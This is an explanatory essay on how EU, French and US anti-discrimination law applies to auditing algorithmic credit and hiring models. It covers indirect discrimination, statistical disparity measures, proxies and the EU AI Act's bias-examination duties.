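| 2000/43 | Racial or ethnic origin | Work, training, social protection, healthcare, education, goods and services, housing |
| 2000/78 | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Work and vocational training |
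| 2006/54 | Sex | Work, pay, occupational pensions |
| 2004/113 | Sex | Goods and services, except media content, advertising and education |
| 79/7 | Sex | State social security |

For the bank with 200 applicants, these directives forbid discrimination by ethnic origin and sex, but not by religion, disability, age or sexual orientation. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, covers those four grounds too, but only for consumer credit other than mortgages. It forbids lenders to set conditions that discriminate on any ground listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, although lenders may set different conditions when objective criteria justify them.

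*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) points out that the main equality directives do not prohibit treating people worse because of their income or social background. It also notes that the Court has not recognised discrimination that arises only from a combination of grounds. In Parris (2016), the Court held that a claimant who could not prove discrimination by age or by sexual orientation alone could not prove it by the two combined. An auditor should still test combined groups such as older women, because a disparity there may reveal a problem with one of the grounds alone.

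### The definitions, phrase by phrase

The fullest reading of the definitions is in the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), a dispute about electricity meters. In 1999 and 2000, in a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, the electricity distributor CHEZ fixed the meters to concrete pylons six to seven metres above the ground. In other districts it placed them at 1.70 metres. CHEZ said the height was a response to tampering and illegal connections. Ms Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, could not read her meter and believed the company was overcharging her.

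Her claim rested on the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), usually called the Race Equality Directive. It defines direct discrimination as treating someone worse, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than another person is, has been or would be treated in a "comparable situation".

**"On grounds of"** concerns the reason for the treatment. In CHEZ the Court held it sufficient that ethnic origin determined the decision. The origin need not be the claimant's own. Ms Nikolova told the Court that she was not Roma, and it held that the directive still protected her because she suffered alongside her neighbours from a measure aimed at them. If a lender rates a whole district lower because of its residents' ethnic origin, residents of other origins may also have a claim.

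A **"comparable situation"** requires a comparator, who may be hypothetical because the directive includes how another person "would be" treated. The Court looks at everything that characterises the two situations. It considered all of a distributor's customers in an urban area comparable with regard to the provision of a readable meter, whichever district they lived in. A bank would presumably argue that two loan applicants are comparable only if they present the same risk, and a court would then have to ask whether the bank had measured that risk properly.

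An "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" is unlawful indirect discrimination if it would put people of a given origin at a "particular disadvantage" and the respondent cannot justify it objectively.

**"Apparently neutral"** means neutral at first glance. The Bulgarian court had asked whether the neutrality had to be obvious, and the Court of Justice replied that a practice need only be ostensibly neutral, provided it relied on factors "different from and not equivalent to the protected characteristic". A score built from income and payment history would normally qualify as apparently neutral. Indirect discrimination does not require intent, and the Court also rejected a Bulgarian provision that seemed to require an ethnic reason for it.

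The words **"would put"** let a court act on a practice's likely effect. Under an earlier directive, from 1997, the test was whether a practice disadvantaged "a substantially higher proportion" of one sex, which encouraged courts to count the people already affected. Under the present wording, an auditor who finds a large disparity in a test dataset has legally relevant evidence before the model has refused any customers.

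In CHEZ, the Court held that a practice causes **"particular disadvantage"** if it works especially against people of one origin, and that the disadvantage need not be serious.

A respondent may argue again at this stage that the groups are not comparable. When domestic workers challenged their exclusion from unemployment insurance in Spain, the Spanish government argued that their situation differed from that of other employees. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument as irrelevant to a claim of indirect discrimination. Any real difference between the groups had to be considered later, as part of the justification. Equal pay is an exception, because the right depends on people doing the same work or work of equal value. In Air Nostrum (2024), cabin crew, mostly women, received lower meal allowances than pilots, mostly men, and the Court found no indirect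 discrimination because the two jobs were not of equal value.

### What the Court has done with numbers

The Court developed its doctrine of indirect discrimination in cases about part-time work. In Bilka (1986), a German department store gave part-time employees an occupational pension only if they had worked full time for at least 15 of the previous 20 years. The rule did not mention sex. The Court held that the rule would breach the equal pay principle if a "much lower proportion" of women than men worked full time, unless the store could explain the rule by factors unrelated to sex. The Court did not say how much lower the proportion had to be.

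In 1997 British judges asked the Court for exactly that. Under a 1985 rule, employees in the United Kingdom could claim compensation for unfair dismissal only after two years in their job. Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez had each worked for about 15 months. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition.

The applicants in *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999) argued before the Court of Justice of the European Union that anything more than a minimal difference should count if the data were reliable. The European Commission proposed a test of statistical significance, and the UK government wanted to require a markedly different impact. The Court asked whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women could meet the condition, and said that the 1985 figures did not appear to show this. It added that a "lesser but persistent and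 relatively constant disparity over a long period" might also be enough, and left the conclusion to the British judges. In 2000 a majority of the House of Lords decided that the gap, which had lasted for years, was large enough, but the applicants lost because the judges accepted the government's justification.

Under the judgment, a court should compare the proportions of men who can and cannot meet the condition with the same proportions for women. Counting the women affected is not enough, because that number also depends on how many women work.

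The Court of Justice used the same method in its 2022 case about Spanish domestic workers. About 95.5% of the workers in the special scheme were women, but the Court also considered everyone in the general social security system, to which the special scheme belonged. Domestic workers made up 4.72% of the women in the general system (366,991 of 7,770,798) and 0.21% of the men (17,171 of 8,101,899). The Court called the first proportion "significantly greater" and found a particular disadvantage, provided that the Spanish judge accepted the statistics as valid, representative and significant.

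Converting both cases into the measures used in audits gives a surprising result.

| | Unfair dismissal, 1985 | Domestic workers, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Women / men not disadvantaged | 68.9% / 77.4% | 95.28% / 99.79% |
| Impact ratio | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Gap in percentage points | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Women / men disadvantaged | 31.1% / 22.6% | 4.72% / 0.21% |
| Women's rate of disadvantage divided by men's | 1.4 | 22 |

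The finding of disadvantage was clearer for the Spanish rule, even though that rule's impact ratio is closer to 1 and its gap in percentage points is smaller. Both rules would have passed the four-fifths test. If a and b are the shares of women and men who lose out, the impact ratio is (1 − a) / (1 − b), which stays close to 1 when both shares are small, even if a is many times larger than b. Only the last line of the table matches the Court's conclusions. An audit of a model that refuses few people should therefore report the ratio of refusal rates as well as the impact ratio. For the loan model that accepts 76 people in group A and 55 in group B, the refusal rates are 24% and 45%, so members of B are nearly twice as likely to be refused.

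In 2024 the Court settled a further point about comparison groups in a German case. KfH, which runs dialysis centres, paid an overtime supplement only for hours beyond a full-time week, so part-time staff had to work many extra hours before they earned it. Women were a majority of both its part-time and its full-time employees. The Court held that the rule discriminates indirectly if it disadvantages a significantly greater proportion of women than of men, and that the claimants need not show that the favoured group is mostly men.

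None of these judgments sets a fixed threshold, and their wording varies between "much lower", "considerably smaller", "far more persons" and "significantly greater". The Court also expects national judges to check that figures cover enough people and do not reflect a chance or short-term effect, but it has never prescribed a significance test. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, see the vagueness as deliberate. They argue that the acceptable size of a disparity depends on the harm, the group affected and a country's legal and political background, which judges can weigh case by case. They also see a drawback, since a company left to choose its own measure can pick the one that makes its system look best.

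In CHEZ, the Court of Justice had no statistics on how many Roma lived in the Dupnitsa district. But the district was commonly known as the town's largest Roma district, and the parties agreed that CHEZ mounted meters high up only in districts of that kind. From this the Court inferred that the practice was liable to affect Roma people in "considerably greater proportions". The preamble to the Race Equality Directive likewise treats statistics as only one possible form of evidence. Discrimination by an algorithm is harder to prove without statistics. People could see the high pylons from the street, but, as *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) points out, a loan applicant sees only one refusal and cannot tell whether the bank refuses women more often than men.

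### How the burden of proof shifts

Article 8 of the Race Equality Directive shifts the burden of proof to the respondent once the claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume direct or indirect discrimination. The respondent must then prove that there was none. Directives 2000/78 and 2006/54 contain the same rule. Member states may adopt rules of evidence more favourable to claimants. They need not shift the burden where the court investigates the facts itself, and the rule does not apply to criminal proceedings.

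The CHEZ case shows what kind of facts can support a presumption of direct discrimination. The company had raised the meters only in Roma districts. According to the Bulgarian equality commission, the company had asserted in other cases that Roma people were mainly responsible for the damage. When the Bulgarian court asked for evidence of tampering, the company replied that the tampering was common knowledge. It had also applied the practice for years to every resident, including those whose meters nobody had tampered with. If the national court found these facts sufficient, the company would have to prove that its reasons had nothing to do with the ethnic make-up of the districts.

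Two older rulings are relevant to systems that outsiders cannot inspect. In Danfoss (1989), employees could not work out how their employer calculated individual pay supplements. The Court held that once a woman showed that women earned less on average across a relatively large group of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. In Meister (2012), the Court held that a rejected job applicant had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that national judges could take into account the employer's refusal to disclose any information.

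The reasoning in Danfoss applies well to an opaque scoring model. A claimant who can show a marked gap in average outcomes should not have to identify the variable responsible. Obtaining those averages is difficult, however, because the firm usually holds the data.

### Objective justification

If a practice causes a particular disadvantage, the respondent can still defend it by proving that it serves a legitimate aim and that the means are "appropriate and necessary". The Court said in CHEZ that judges must interpret this defence strictly where ethnic origin is involved. It then took the company's case apart in stages:

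1. **Aim.** Preventing fraud, protecting people from electrocution and keeping the supply secure were all legitimate.
2. **Evidence.** CHEZ had to show that tampering had happened, how common it was, and why a major risk remained some 25 years after the practice began. It could not rely on common knowledge.
3. **Appropriateness.** Raising the meters did seem capable of stopping people from tampering with them.
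4. **Necessity.** The practice would fail if a less restrictive measure could solve the problem. The equality commission had told the Court that other distributors had returned their meters to normal height and used other techniques.
5. **Balance.** Even if nothing else worked as well, the harm to residents could outweigh the benefit. Most of them had done nothing wrong, yet they could not check their bills and lived with a practice the Court called offensive and stigmatising.

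The Court left the final decision to the Bulgarian judge but made its own view fairly plain: the disadvantages seemed disproportionate.

Governments have more discretion in social policy, but they too need evidence. In Seymour-Smith the United Kingdom argued that employers would hire more people if new recruits could not sue for unfair dismissal. The Court accepted the aim but held that "mere generalisations" about recruitment could not justify the rule. Spain defended its exclusion of domestic workers as a way to protect jobs and prevent benefit fraud, since inspectors cannot easily enter private homes. The Court accepted these aims too, but required a state to pursue them consistently. Spain insured other people who worked in private homes, such as gardeners and drivers, against unemployment. The Court held that the exclusion was unlawful, as it announced in the press release *Spanish legislation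 excluding domestic workers from unemployment benefit* (2022).

The European defence is harder to make out than the American one on the question of alternatives, which matters most for model choice. Under Title VII, once a practice has been justified, the claimant must identify an equally effective alternative. In the EU the respondent must prove necessity, so it has to address alternatives itself. If the bank uses the model that satisfies predictive parity, it would need to explain why it did not choose the one with equal error rates, which accepts 15 more people from group B. It could point to the eight extra defaults under that model, but it would have to support its argument about cost with figures, and a judge might still conclude that the disadvantage to group B outweighs the benefit of avoiding those defaults.

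### When a proxy amounts to direct discrimination

So far the bank's model has relied on neutral variables, and the bank has been able to offer a justification. If a court classifies the case as direct discrimination, the bank loses most of its ability to justify the model. The Race Equality Directive has only two exceptions for direct discrimination, and neither helps a lender. One covers jobs for which ethnic origin is a genuine requirement, and the other covers measures by which a state compensates a disadvantaged group. A bank that treated applicants worse because of their ethnic origin could not defend itself by showing that its predictions were accurate.

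Deleting the column for ethnic origin does not always avoid direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues explain that the Court treats a criterion as direct discrimination when it is "inseparably linked" to a protected ground. The standard example is Dekker (1990), in which an employer refused to hire a woman because she was pregnant. The Court treated this as direct sex discrimination because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant, even though most women are not pregnant.

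A rule can discriminate directly even if it also excludes some people outside the protected group. In Hay (2013), a French branch of the bank Crédit Agricole gave employees extra leave and a bonus when they married. Frédéric Hay had entered a civil partnership with a man when French law did not let same-sex couples marry. Employees in different-sex civil partnerships did not get these benefits either, but they could have married. The Court found direct discrimination because no employee in a same-sex couple could qualify.

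| Criterion | Is everyone it disadvantages in the protected group? | Does it disadvantage every member of that group to whom it applies? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy (Dekker) | Yes | No | Direct |
| Marriage (Hay) | No | Yes | Direct |
| Minimum height of 1.70 m (Kalliri, 2017) | No | No | Indirect |
| Living in a Roma district (CHEZ) | No | No | Direct if ethnic origin was the reason; otherwise indirect |

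In Kalliri, applicants to the Greek police had to be at least 1.70 metres tall. The rule excluded far more women than men, but it also excluded some men and admitted some women, so it was only indirectly discriminatory and Greece could try to justify it.

A model that uses a perfect proxy belongs with the first two rows. Suppose a bank's software refuses anyone whose phone has a particular app, and only members of group B use that app. Everyone refused for having the app is a member of B, just as if the software had read the group from the application form. In the language of CHEZ, having the app is equivalent to the protected characteristic, so it is not even apparently neutral. Weerts and colleagues stress that direct discrimination, unlike disparate treatment in the United States, does not depend on intent, so the bank need not have meant any harm.

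Real proxies are rarely perfect. A model might combine postcode, spending and browsing data in a way that identifies members of B correctly 95% of the time. There is a good argument for treating this as direct discrimination too, because if a few misclassified applicants made it indirect discrimination, any firm could use the wider defence by replacing group membership with a close proxy. But this argument is hard to limit, since many useful variables carry some information about ethnic origin. If a strong correlation were enough, cases like Kalliri would become direct discrimination, and respondents could no longer justify rules that may have good reasons behind them.

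The Court was cautious in Jyske Finans (2017), the case closest to lending. A Danish car-loan company asked applicants, including a Danish citizen born in Bosnia, for extra proof of identity if their driving licences showed they were born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. The Court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination by ethnic origin, reasoning that country of birth does not by itself determine ethnic origin and that the practice did not single out any particular ethnic group. Auditors therefore have reason not to compare "natives" with everyone else, because a claim of indirect discrimination requires showing that the practice disadvantages a particular ethnic group.

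Under CHEZ, a claimant can also prove direct discrimination with an imperfect proxy by showing the reason for the decision. Non-Roma people lived in the Dupnitsa district and Roma people lived elsewhere, but that did not prevent a finding of direct discrimination if the company had introduced or maintained the practice for reasons relating to ethnic origin. The same reasoning would clearly apply to a firm that deliberately used postcodes to avoid an ethnic group, a practice that Zuiderveen Borgesius calls "algorithmic red-lining".

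"Maintained" may prove the more important word for algorithms. A developer who did not know that a variable stood in for ethnic origin had no ethnic reason for including it. Once an audit report has pointed this out, the firm can no longer say it did not know, and it should be ready to prove that it kept the variable for a reason unrelated to ethnic origin. None of these rulings concerned a proxy that a model had learned from data, so it remains unclear whether using a strong but imperfect proxy is direct or indirect discrimination. The practical course is to examine near-perfect proxies first and not to rely on accuracy as the only defence.

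The distinction between direct and indirect discrimination matters less for age at work, because Directive 2000/78 lets states allow even direct differences of treatment based on age if a legitimate aim justifies them and the means are appropriate and necessary.

### French law

France has two definitions of discrimination, one criminal and one civil. Article 225-1 of the Penal Code defines discrimination as any distinction between persons based on a protected ground, of which Chhun and colleagues count 26. Article 225-2 sets a penalty of up to three years in prison and a fine of €45,000 for certain acts based on such a distinction, including refusing to hire someone or to supply a good or service.

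The criminal definition fits direct discrimination because it refers to a distinction and does not mention neutral practices or particular disadvantages. The prosecution must prove that the accused acted intentionally, and the burden of proof does not shift to the accused. A gap in selection rates would therefore not establish the offence on its own, though it might lead investigators to look for a deliberate choice behind it.

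The Law of 27 May 2008, which transposed the EU definitions, is likely to be more relevant to most audits. Under its Article 1, direct discrimination occurs when someone is treated less favourably, on a protected ground, than another person in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination is a provision, criterion or practice that appears neutral but is liable to cause a particular disadvantage for people on one of those grounds, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means are necessary and appropriate. The French *susceptible d'entraîner*, "liable to cause", corresponds to "would put" in the EU definition, so a claimant can rely on a likely effect here too. Article 4 shifts the burden of proof, except in criminal courts.

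The directives compare the claimant with someone who is, has been or "would be" treated better. The French law says *ne l'aura été*, "will have been", which seems to leave less room for comparison with a hypothetical person. This difference could affect a claim, but it should rarely decide one, because French judges must interpret the law in line with the directives as far as they can.

The longer list of grounds has a greater effect on an audit. The French texts prohibit discrimination based on membership of a nation, while the Race Equality Directive expressly excludes differences based on nationality. The French texts have also covered particular vulnerability due to a person's economic situation since 2016, where this is apparent or known to the person who discriminates, and place of residence since 2014. Chhun and colleagues write that postcode and place of residence are not protected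 grounds, which is correct for the EU directives but not for France. In France, using a postcode may itself be a distinction on a protected ground, so an auditor cannot treat it only as a possible proxy for ethnic origin.

On some grounds, French law allows more defences to direct discrimination than the Race Equality Directive does. Without them, French lenders and insurers would find it very difficult to comply. For goods and services, Article 2 of the 2008 Law allows differences of treatment on the listed grounds if they have a legitimate aim and the means are necessary and appropriate. This exception does not cover differences based on origin or on real or supposed membership of an ethnic group or race. An insurer that charges more in a flood-prone postcode can therefore defend the difference as one based on residence. But if a court finds that the insurer used the postcode because of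 the ethnic origin of the people who live there, the price difference is direct discrimination by origin, and evidence about flood risk cannot justify it.

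## Does US law protect groups and European law individuals?

US disparate impact and EU indirect discrimination both involve comparing groups, but Besse, Castets-Renard and colleagues (2018) described the two systems as opposites in *L'IA du Quotidien peut elle être Éthique?*, an October preprint by three statisticians and a law professor. They wrote that in the US the impact ratio makes it possible to detect, and even penalise, discrimination against a group, but that this was far from true of France or the rest of Europe, where legislation recognised only individual cases.

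If French law protected individuals rather than groups, selection rates and error rates by group would have little legal value in a French audit. The auditor would instead use a measure such as individual or counterfactual fairness to look for people whom the model treated worse because of a protected ground.

Other versions of the paper moderate the claim. *Can Everyday AI be Ethical?*, the English version, acknowledges that European legislation has recognised collective discrimination, though "very rarely". A revised version appeared in the journal *Statistique et société* in December 2018 under almost the same French title, *L'IA du quotidien peut-elle être éthique ?*. It says that the law protects both individuals and groups, quotes the French definition of indirect discrimination, and drops the sentence about France and Europe. It still says that French law emphasises the individual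 and does not explain how to establish discrimination against a group. How strongly the paper supports the contrast therefore depends on the version cited.

### The case for the contrast

The French Penal Code is the best support for the October claim. It punishes distinctions between persons, each of which affects one individual, and it requires intent, which a gap between two group averages cannot prove by itself.

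French methods of proof support the same conclusion. In paired testing, two applicants who differ only in a protected ground apply for the same job or service. In June 2002 the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, accepted evidence gathered by testers at a nightclub in Tours. Parliament later confirmed in the Penal Code that discrimination is an offence even if the victim applied only to prove it.

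Besse and colleagues suggest testing an algorithm by changing the sex or origin recorded for each person in a test sample, running the model again and seeing whose decision changes. They consider anyone who gets a better decision after the change a victim of discrimination, even if there are too few such people for the result to be statistically significant and a test comparing group averages would miss them.

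Group claims in Europe also lack data and a threshold. American statistics include ethnic and racial groups, as Kirat and colleagues note, but EU data protection law in principle forbids processing data on ethnic origin. Besse and colleagues add that statisticians have proposed too many measures of discrimination, and say they know of no legal basis for choosing one. In a 2018 government-commissioned report, the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani called for a "discrimination impact assessment" to fill this gap and complement the impact assessment in EU data protection law, which covers individuals' data, not groups.

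These obstacles make discrimination against a group hard to prove in France, but the law still covers it, because the civil definition of 2008 includes indirect discrimination. Paired testing is also used in the United States. In Havens Realty v. Coleman (1982), the US Supreme Court let a Black tester sue a company that had falsely told her it had no apartments available, even if she had never meant to rent one.

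### Group comparisons and missing victims in Europe

The Court of Justice was comparing groups long before 2018, in Bilka and Seymour-Smith. The European doctrine also has American roots. Kirat and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Julie Suk, report that British politicians learned of Griggs v. Duke Power on a visit to the United States in the early 1970s. They adopted the idea as indirect discrimination in the Sex Discrimination Act of 1975 and the Race Relations Act of 1976. The Court of Justice decided Bilka ten years later.

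The EU rules do not always require an individual victim either. The director of Feryn, a Belgian garage door installer that was looking for fitters, said publicly that the company could not hire people of a certain ethnic origin because customers were reluctant to let them into their homes. Belgium's equality body sued without naming anyone the company had turned away.

The Court of Justice of the European Communities (2008), as the EU's court was then called, ruled that an employer's public statements about whom it would not recruit were direct discrimination even without an identifiable complainant, because they could seriously deter people from applying (press release, *Les déclarations publiques par lesquelles un employeur fait savoir qu'il ne recrute…*). The statements were also enough to raise a presumption that the company's hiring policy was discriminatory, which the company had to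 rebut. Sanctions had to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive even without a known victim. A national court could publicise its finding, order the employer to stop, or award damages to the body that brought the case.

Feryn shows that European law recognises more than individual cases. It supports group measures less strongly, because the evidence was a director's statements and nobody had to compare selection rates. Brightmine's *Centrum voor Gelijkheid van Kansen en voor Racismebestrijding v Firma Feryn NV* explains that the Race Equality Directive permits states to let associations sue without an identifiable complainant but does not require them to.

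In 2020 the Court applied similar reasoning to an Italian lawyer who had said on the radio that he would not hire gay people, although his firm was not recruiting at the time. An association of lawyers brought the case. If a company announced a discriminatory rule for its hiring software, an organisation with the same powers could challenge the company before the software had rejected anyone.

### Why a fair average is no defence in the United States

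American judges have, if anything, said more about individuals than European judges have. The leading case is *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978), which concerned a pension fund for about 10,000 men and 2,000 women. Because women live longer on average, a pension for the average woman costs more. The employer required women to contribute 14.84% more than comparable men, so women took home less pay.

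The employer argued that women as a class lost nothing, because their extra contributions paid for extra years of pension. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that women live longer on average but still ruled for the women. Many of them would die earlier than the average man and get nothing back for the surcharge they had paid for years. Title VII forbids discrimination against "any individual", and the Court read this as requiring "fairness to individuals rather than fairness to classes". With its figures, the employer might defeat a claim that the scheme disadvantaged women as a group, but not a claim that it charged each woman more because of her sex.

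The employer also said that it had based the contributions on longevity, not sex. The Court replied that many factors affect how long a person lives, and that the employer had taken only sex into account. A lender would be reasoning the same way if it added a surcharge for everyone in group B because half the group defaults. Even if the surcharge matched the group's average losses exactly, the 50 members who repay would be paying for the 50 who do not.

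Chief Justice Burger objected in dissent that nobody can know in advance when a particular employee will die, so a pension fund has to rely on statistics, provided they are reliable. This is a serious argument, and it applies to most predictions about people. The majority answered that insurance always makes good risks subsidise bad ones, as when unmarried workers help pay for the pensions of married ones, and that Congress had ruled out dividing workers by sex.

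The Court of Justice reached a similar result in Test-Achats (2011). Directive 2004/113 generally barred insurers from setting different premiums for men and women, but it let member states exempt insurers where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium had used the exemption for life insurance, and a consumer association challenged it. The Court struck the exemption down with effect from 21 December 2012.

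The reasoning in Test-Achats was less individualistic than in Manhart, and the Court of Justice did not discuss women who die younger than average. EU legislators had assumed that men and women were in comparable situations and aimed for equal premiums. The Court held that an exemption with no end date worked against that goal and so conflicted with the equality provisions of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The ruling covers private insurance contracts, so it reaches further into the market than Manhart, which concerned a pension fund run by an employer. In both cases, accurate group statistics did not justify treating the sexes differently.

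Manhart was a disparate-treatment case, where a focus on individuals would be expected. Four years later, in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same focus to disparate impact. A Connecticut state agency used a written test as the first step in choosing permanent supervisors, and Black candidates passed at a much lower rate than white candidates. Shortly before the trial, the agency promoted people from the list of candidates who had passed, and took steps that the appeals court described as an affirmative-action programme.

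| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54.17%) | 206 of 259 (79.54%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, among all candidates | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

An audit of the final promotions alone would have found no disadvantage to Black candidates. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this "bottom line" was no defence. Twenty-two Black candidates had failed a test that the agency had not shown to be related to the job, and promoting 11 others did not remedy the harm to them. The Court pointed to Phillips v. Martin Marietta (1971), in which an employer refused to hire mothers of pre-school children. That rule was not excused by the fact that women made up 75 to 80% of the people hired for the job.

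Under the Uniform Guidelines, by contrast, agencies would not usually act against an employer whose overall selection process had no adverse impact, even if one stage did. The agencies stressed that this was only a policy on which cases to pursue, and that a rejected individual could still sue.

In his dissent in Teal, Justice Powell agreed that Title VII aims to protect individuals. But he argued that a disparate-impact claim proves harm to an individual by inference from what happened to the group, so there can be no violation without an impact on the group. In his view, claimants who relied on group pass rates could not object when the employer answered with group promotion rates.

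His distinction between the purpose of the law and its method of proof is right, and it applies equally to European law. The two women in Seymour-Smith, for example, relied on national percentages to claim compensation for their own dismissals. His conclusion is less convincing, because group figures for the promotions do not show that the test was fair to the people it eliminated.

The group still matters in Teal, though the majority's language rather obscures this. White candidates who failed the same test could not claim disparate impact, even if the test was irrelevant to the job. Four white employees did join the suit, but they sued under a state law that required promotion exams to be job-related.

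European law has a rule for pay that resembles Teal. In Barber (1990), the Court of Justice held that men and women must receive equal amounts for each element of their pay. An employer therefore cannot make up for a worse pension with a better bonus.

### Where comparative lawyers see the differences

Suk's comparison, as Kirat and colleagues relay it, distinguishes US from European law by the kinds of cases involved rather than by whether the law protects groups or individuals. American disparate-impact cases mostly concern race and deal with hiring and promotion, while the European cases mostly concern sex and deal with pay. US courts have excluded equal pay from disparate-impact doctrine and have refused to apply the doctrine to part-time work.

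Suk also finds that an initial presumption of discrimination is easier to raise in Europe, because an American claimant must identify the specific practice that caused the gap. The difference is real but one of degree, since European claimants must also point to a provision, criterion or practice. Under Danfoss, however, an opaque pay system can count against the employer. American law makes an exception to its requirement when a decision process cannot be separated into parts, which might similarly help a claimant challenging an algorithm.

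Kirat and colleagues describe a long retreat by US courts since Griggs, which is broadly fair, but one of their examples is wrong. They report that Dothard v. Rawlinson (1977) upheld physical requirements for prison guards that excluded 40% of women. According to the opinion in Teal, the court in Dothard found that minimum heights and weights were an arbitrary barrier of the kind Title VII forbids. Dothard is close to Kalliri, the Greek police case.

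US federal policy has since moved further from the 2018 description. In its June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel treats disparate impact as a way of detecting hidden intent. Like the majority in Teal, it stresses that Title VII protects "any individual", but it uses those words to narrow the doctrine that Teal had widened.

The office also cites Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups need no extra evidence to prove disparate treatment. It would extend this principle to disparate impact, allowing white or male employees to bring such claims too. If courts adopted the office's view, the contrast between US and EU law would nearly reverse. A gap between groups would be mainly a clue to intent in the United States, while in the EU it could still establish indirect discrimination even if nobody intended it.

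For now, both systems give rights to individuals and let them prove some claims by comparing groups. The table lists the remaining differences for a claim about a neutral practice at work.

| | United States (Title VII) | EU directives | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must show | A particular practice causes a disparate impact; the whole process can count as one practice if its parts are inseparable | A neutral practice would put people sharing a protected ground at a particular disadvantage | The same as the EU test in civil cases; the criminal offence requires an intentional distinction between persons |
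| Numerical presumption | Four-fifths rule, which binds no court and which the EEOC plans to repeal; courts often look for a gap of two or three standard deviations | None; the Court of Justice uses phrases such as "considerably smaller percentage" | None |
| Defence | The employer proves that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity; the claimant can still win with an equally effective alternative | The employer proves a legitimate aim and appropriate, necessary means, so it must deal with alternatives itself | The same as the EU defence in civil cases |
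| Available data | Employers' records by race and sex; the EEOC has proposed ending the workforce reports | Sex and age are easier to obtain; ethnic origin is special category data | The same limits as in the EU |
| Who may sue | The person affected, alone or for a class, after filing a charge with the EEOC; federal agencies, which now give these cases low priority | The person affected, with support from associations; states may also allow suits without an identified victim | The person affected; unions and associations under certain conditions, including in group actions; prosecutors for the criminal offence |

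## What the EU AI Act requires an audit to examine

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, will require firms to test some systems for discrimination before anyone complains. The equality directives forbid discrimination but impose no such duty. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and works much like product safety law, in that whoever makes a risky system must examine it, document the results and correct faults before putting it to use. Its rules on bias specify what an auditor must examine and record, but not which fairness measure to use.

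### Who must look for bias, and from when

The Act places most of its duties on the provider. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's text of the Act as amended, defines a provider as one who develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A bank that builds a credit score for its own use is both. If it buys the score, the seller is the provider and the bank is only a deployer.

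The duty to examine bias covers only "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists most of these by use, including recruitment, education, public benefits, policing, migration and justice. Chhun and colleagues count two uses in finance: assessing individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. A motor insurer's pricing model is therefore outside the list.

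Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Xenidis, in *La protection juridique contre la discrimination algorithmique en Europe*, a study for the Council of Europe, warns that this could exempt a wide range of systems. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so a credit score can hardly qualify. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons, and the authorities may ask to see them.

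The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July the European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late and partly because member states had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Access to documents for bodies that protect fundamental rights (Article 77) |
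| 2 December 2027 | Duties on bias, documentation and impact assessment for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on bias and documentation for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Older private systems have no deadline to comply. If a bank puts a credit score into service before 2 December 2027, the duties will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a vendor that has lawfully supplied one copy before that date can keep supplying the same design afterwards. Discrimination law has no such exemption and already applies to all of these systems.

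The Act does not require a bias examination for systems that are not high-risk. A new Article 4a permits firms to process special category data for such an examination under strict conditions, but it states that it creates no obligation to look for bias in these systems.

### What Articles 9, 10 and 15 ask for

Article 10 covers the training data used to fit the model, the validation data used to help tune it, and the testing data used to check it independently before launch. Under Article 10(2)(f), the provider must examine these data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights, or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". Article 10(2)(g) then requires "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases identified.

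Article 15(4) covers systems that continue to learn after launch. Their biased outputs can become part of their later training data, and the provider must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. The bank with 200 applicants could easily create such a feedback loop. Its predictive-parity model refuses 12 people in group B who would have repaid. Because they get no loans, the bank's next repayment records don't show that they would have repaid, and a model trained on those records may well refuse similar people again.

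Article 9 more broadly requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights throughout the system's life, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Meding (2025) points out in *It's complicated* that the right not to suffer discrimination is one of these rights, so Article 9 indirectly requires an analysis of discrimination too.

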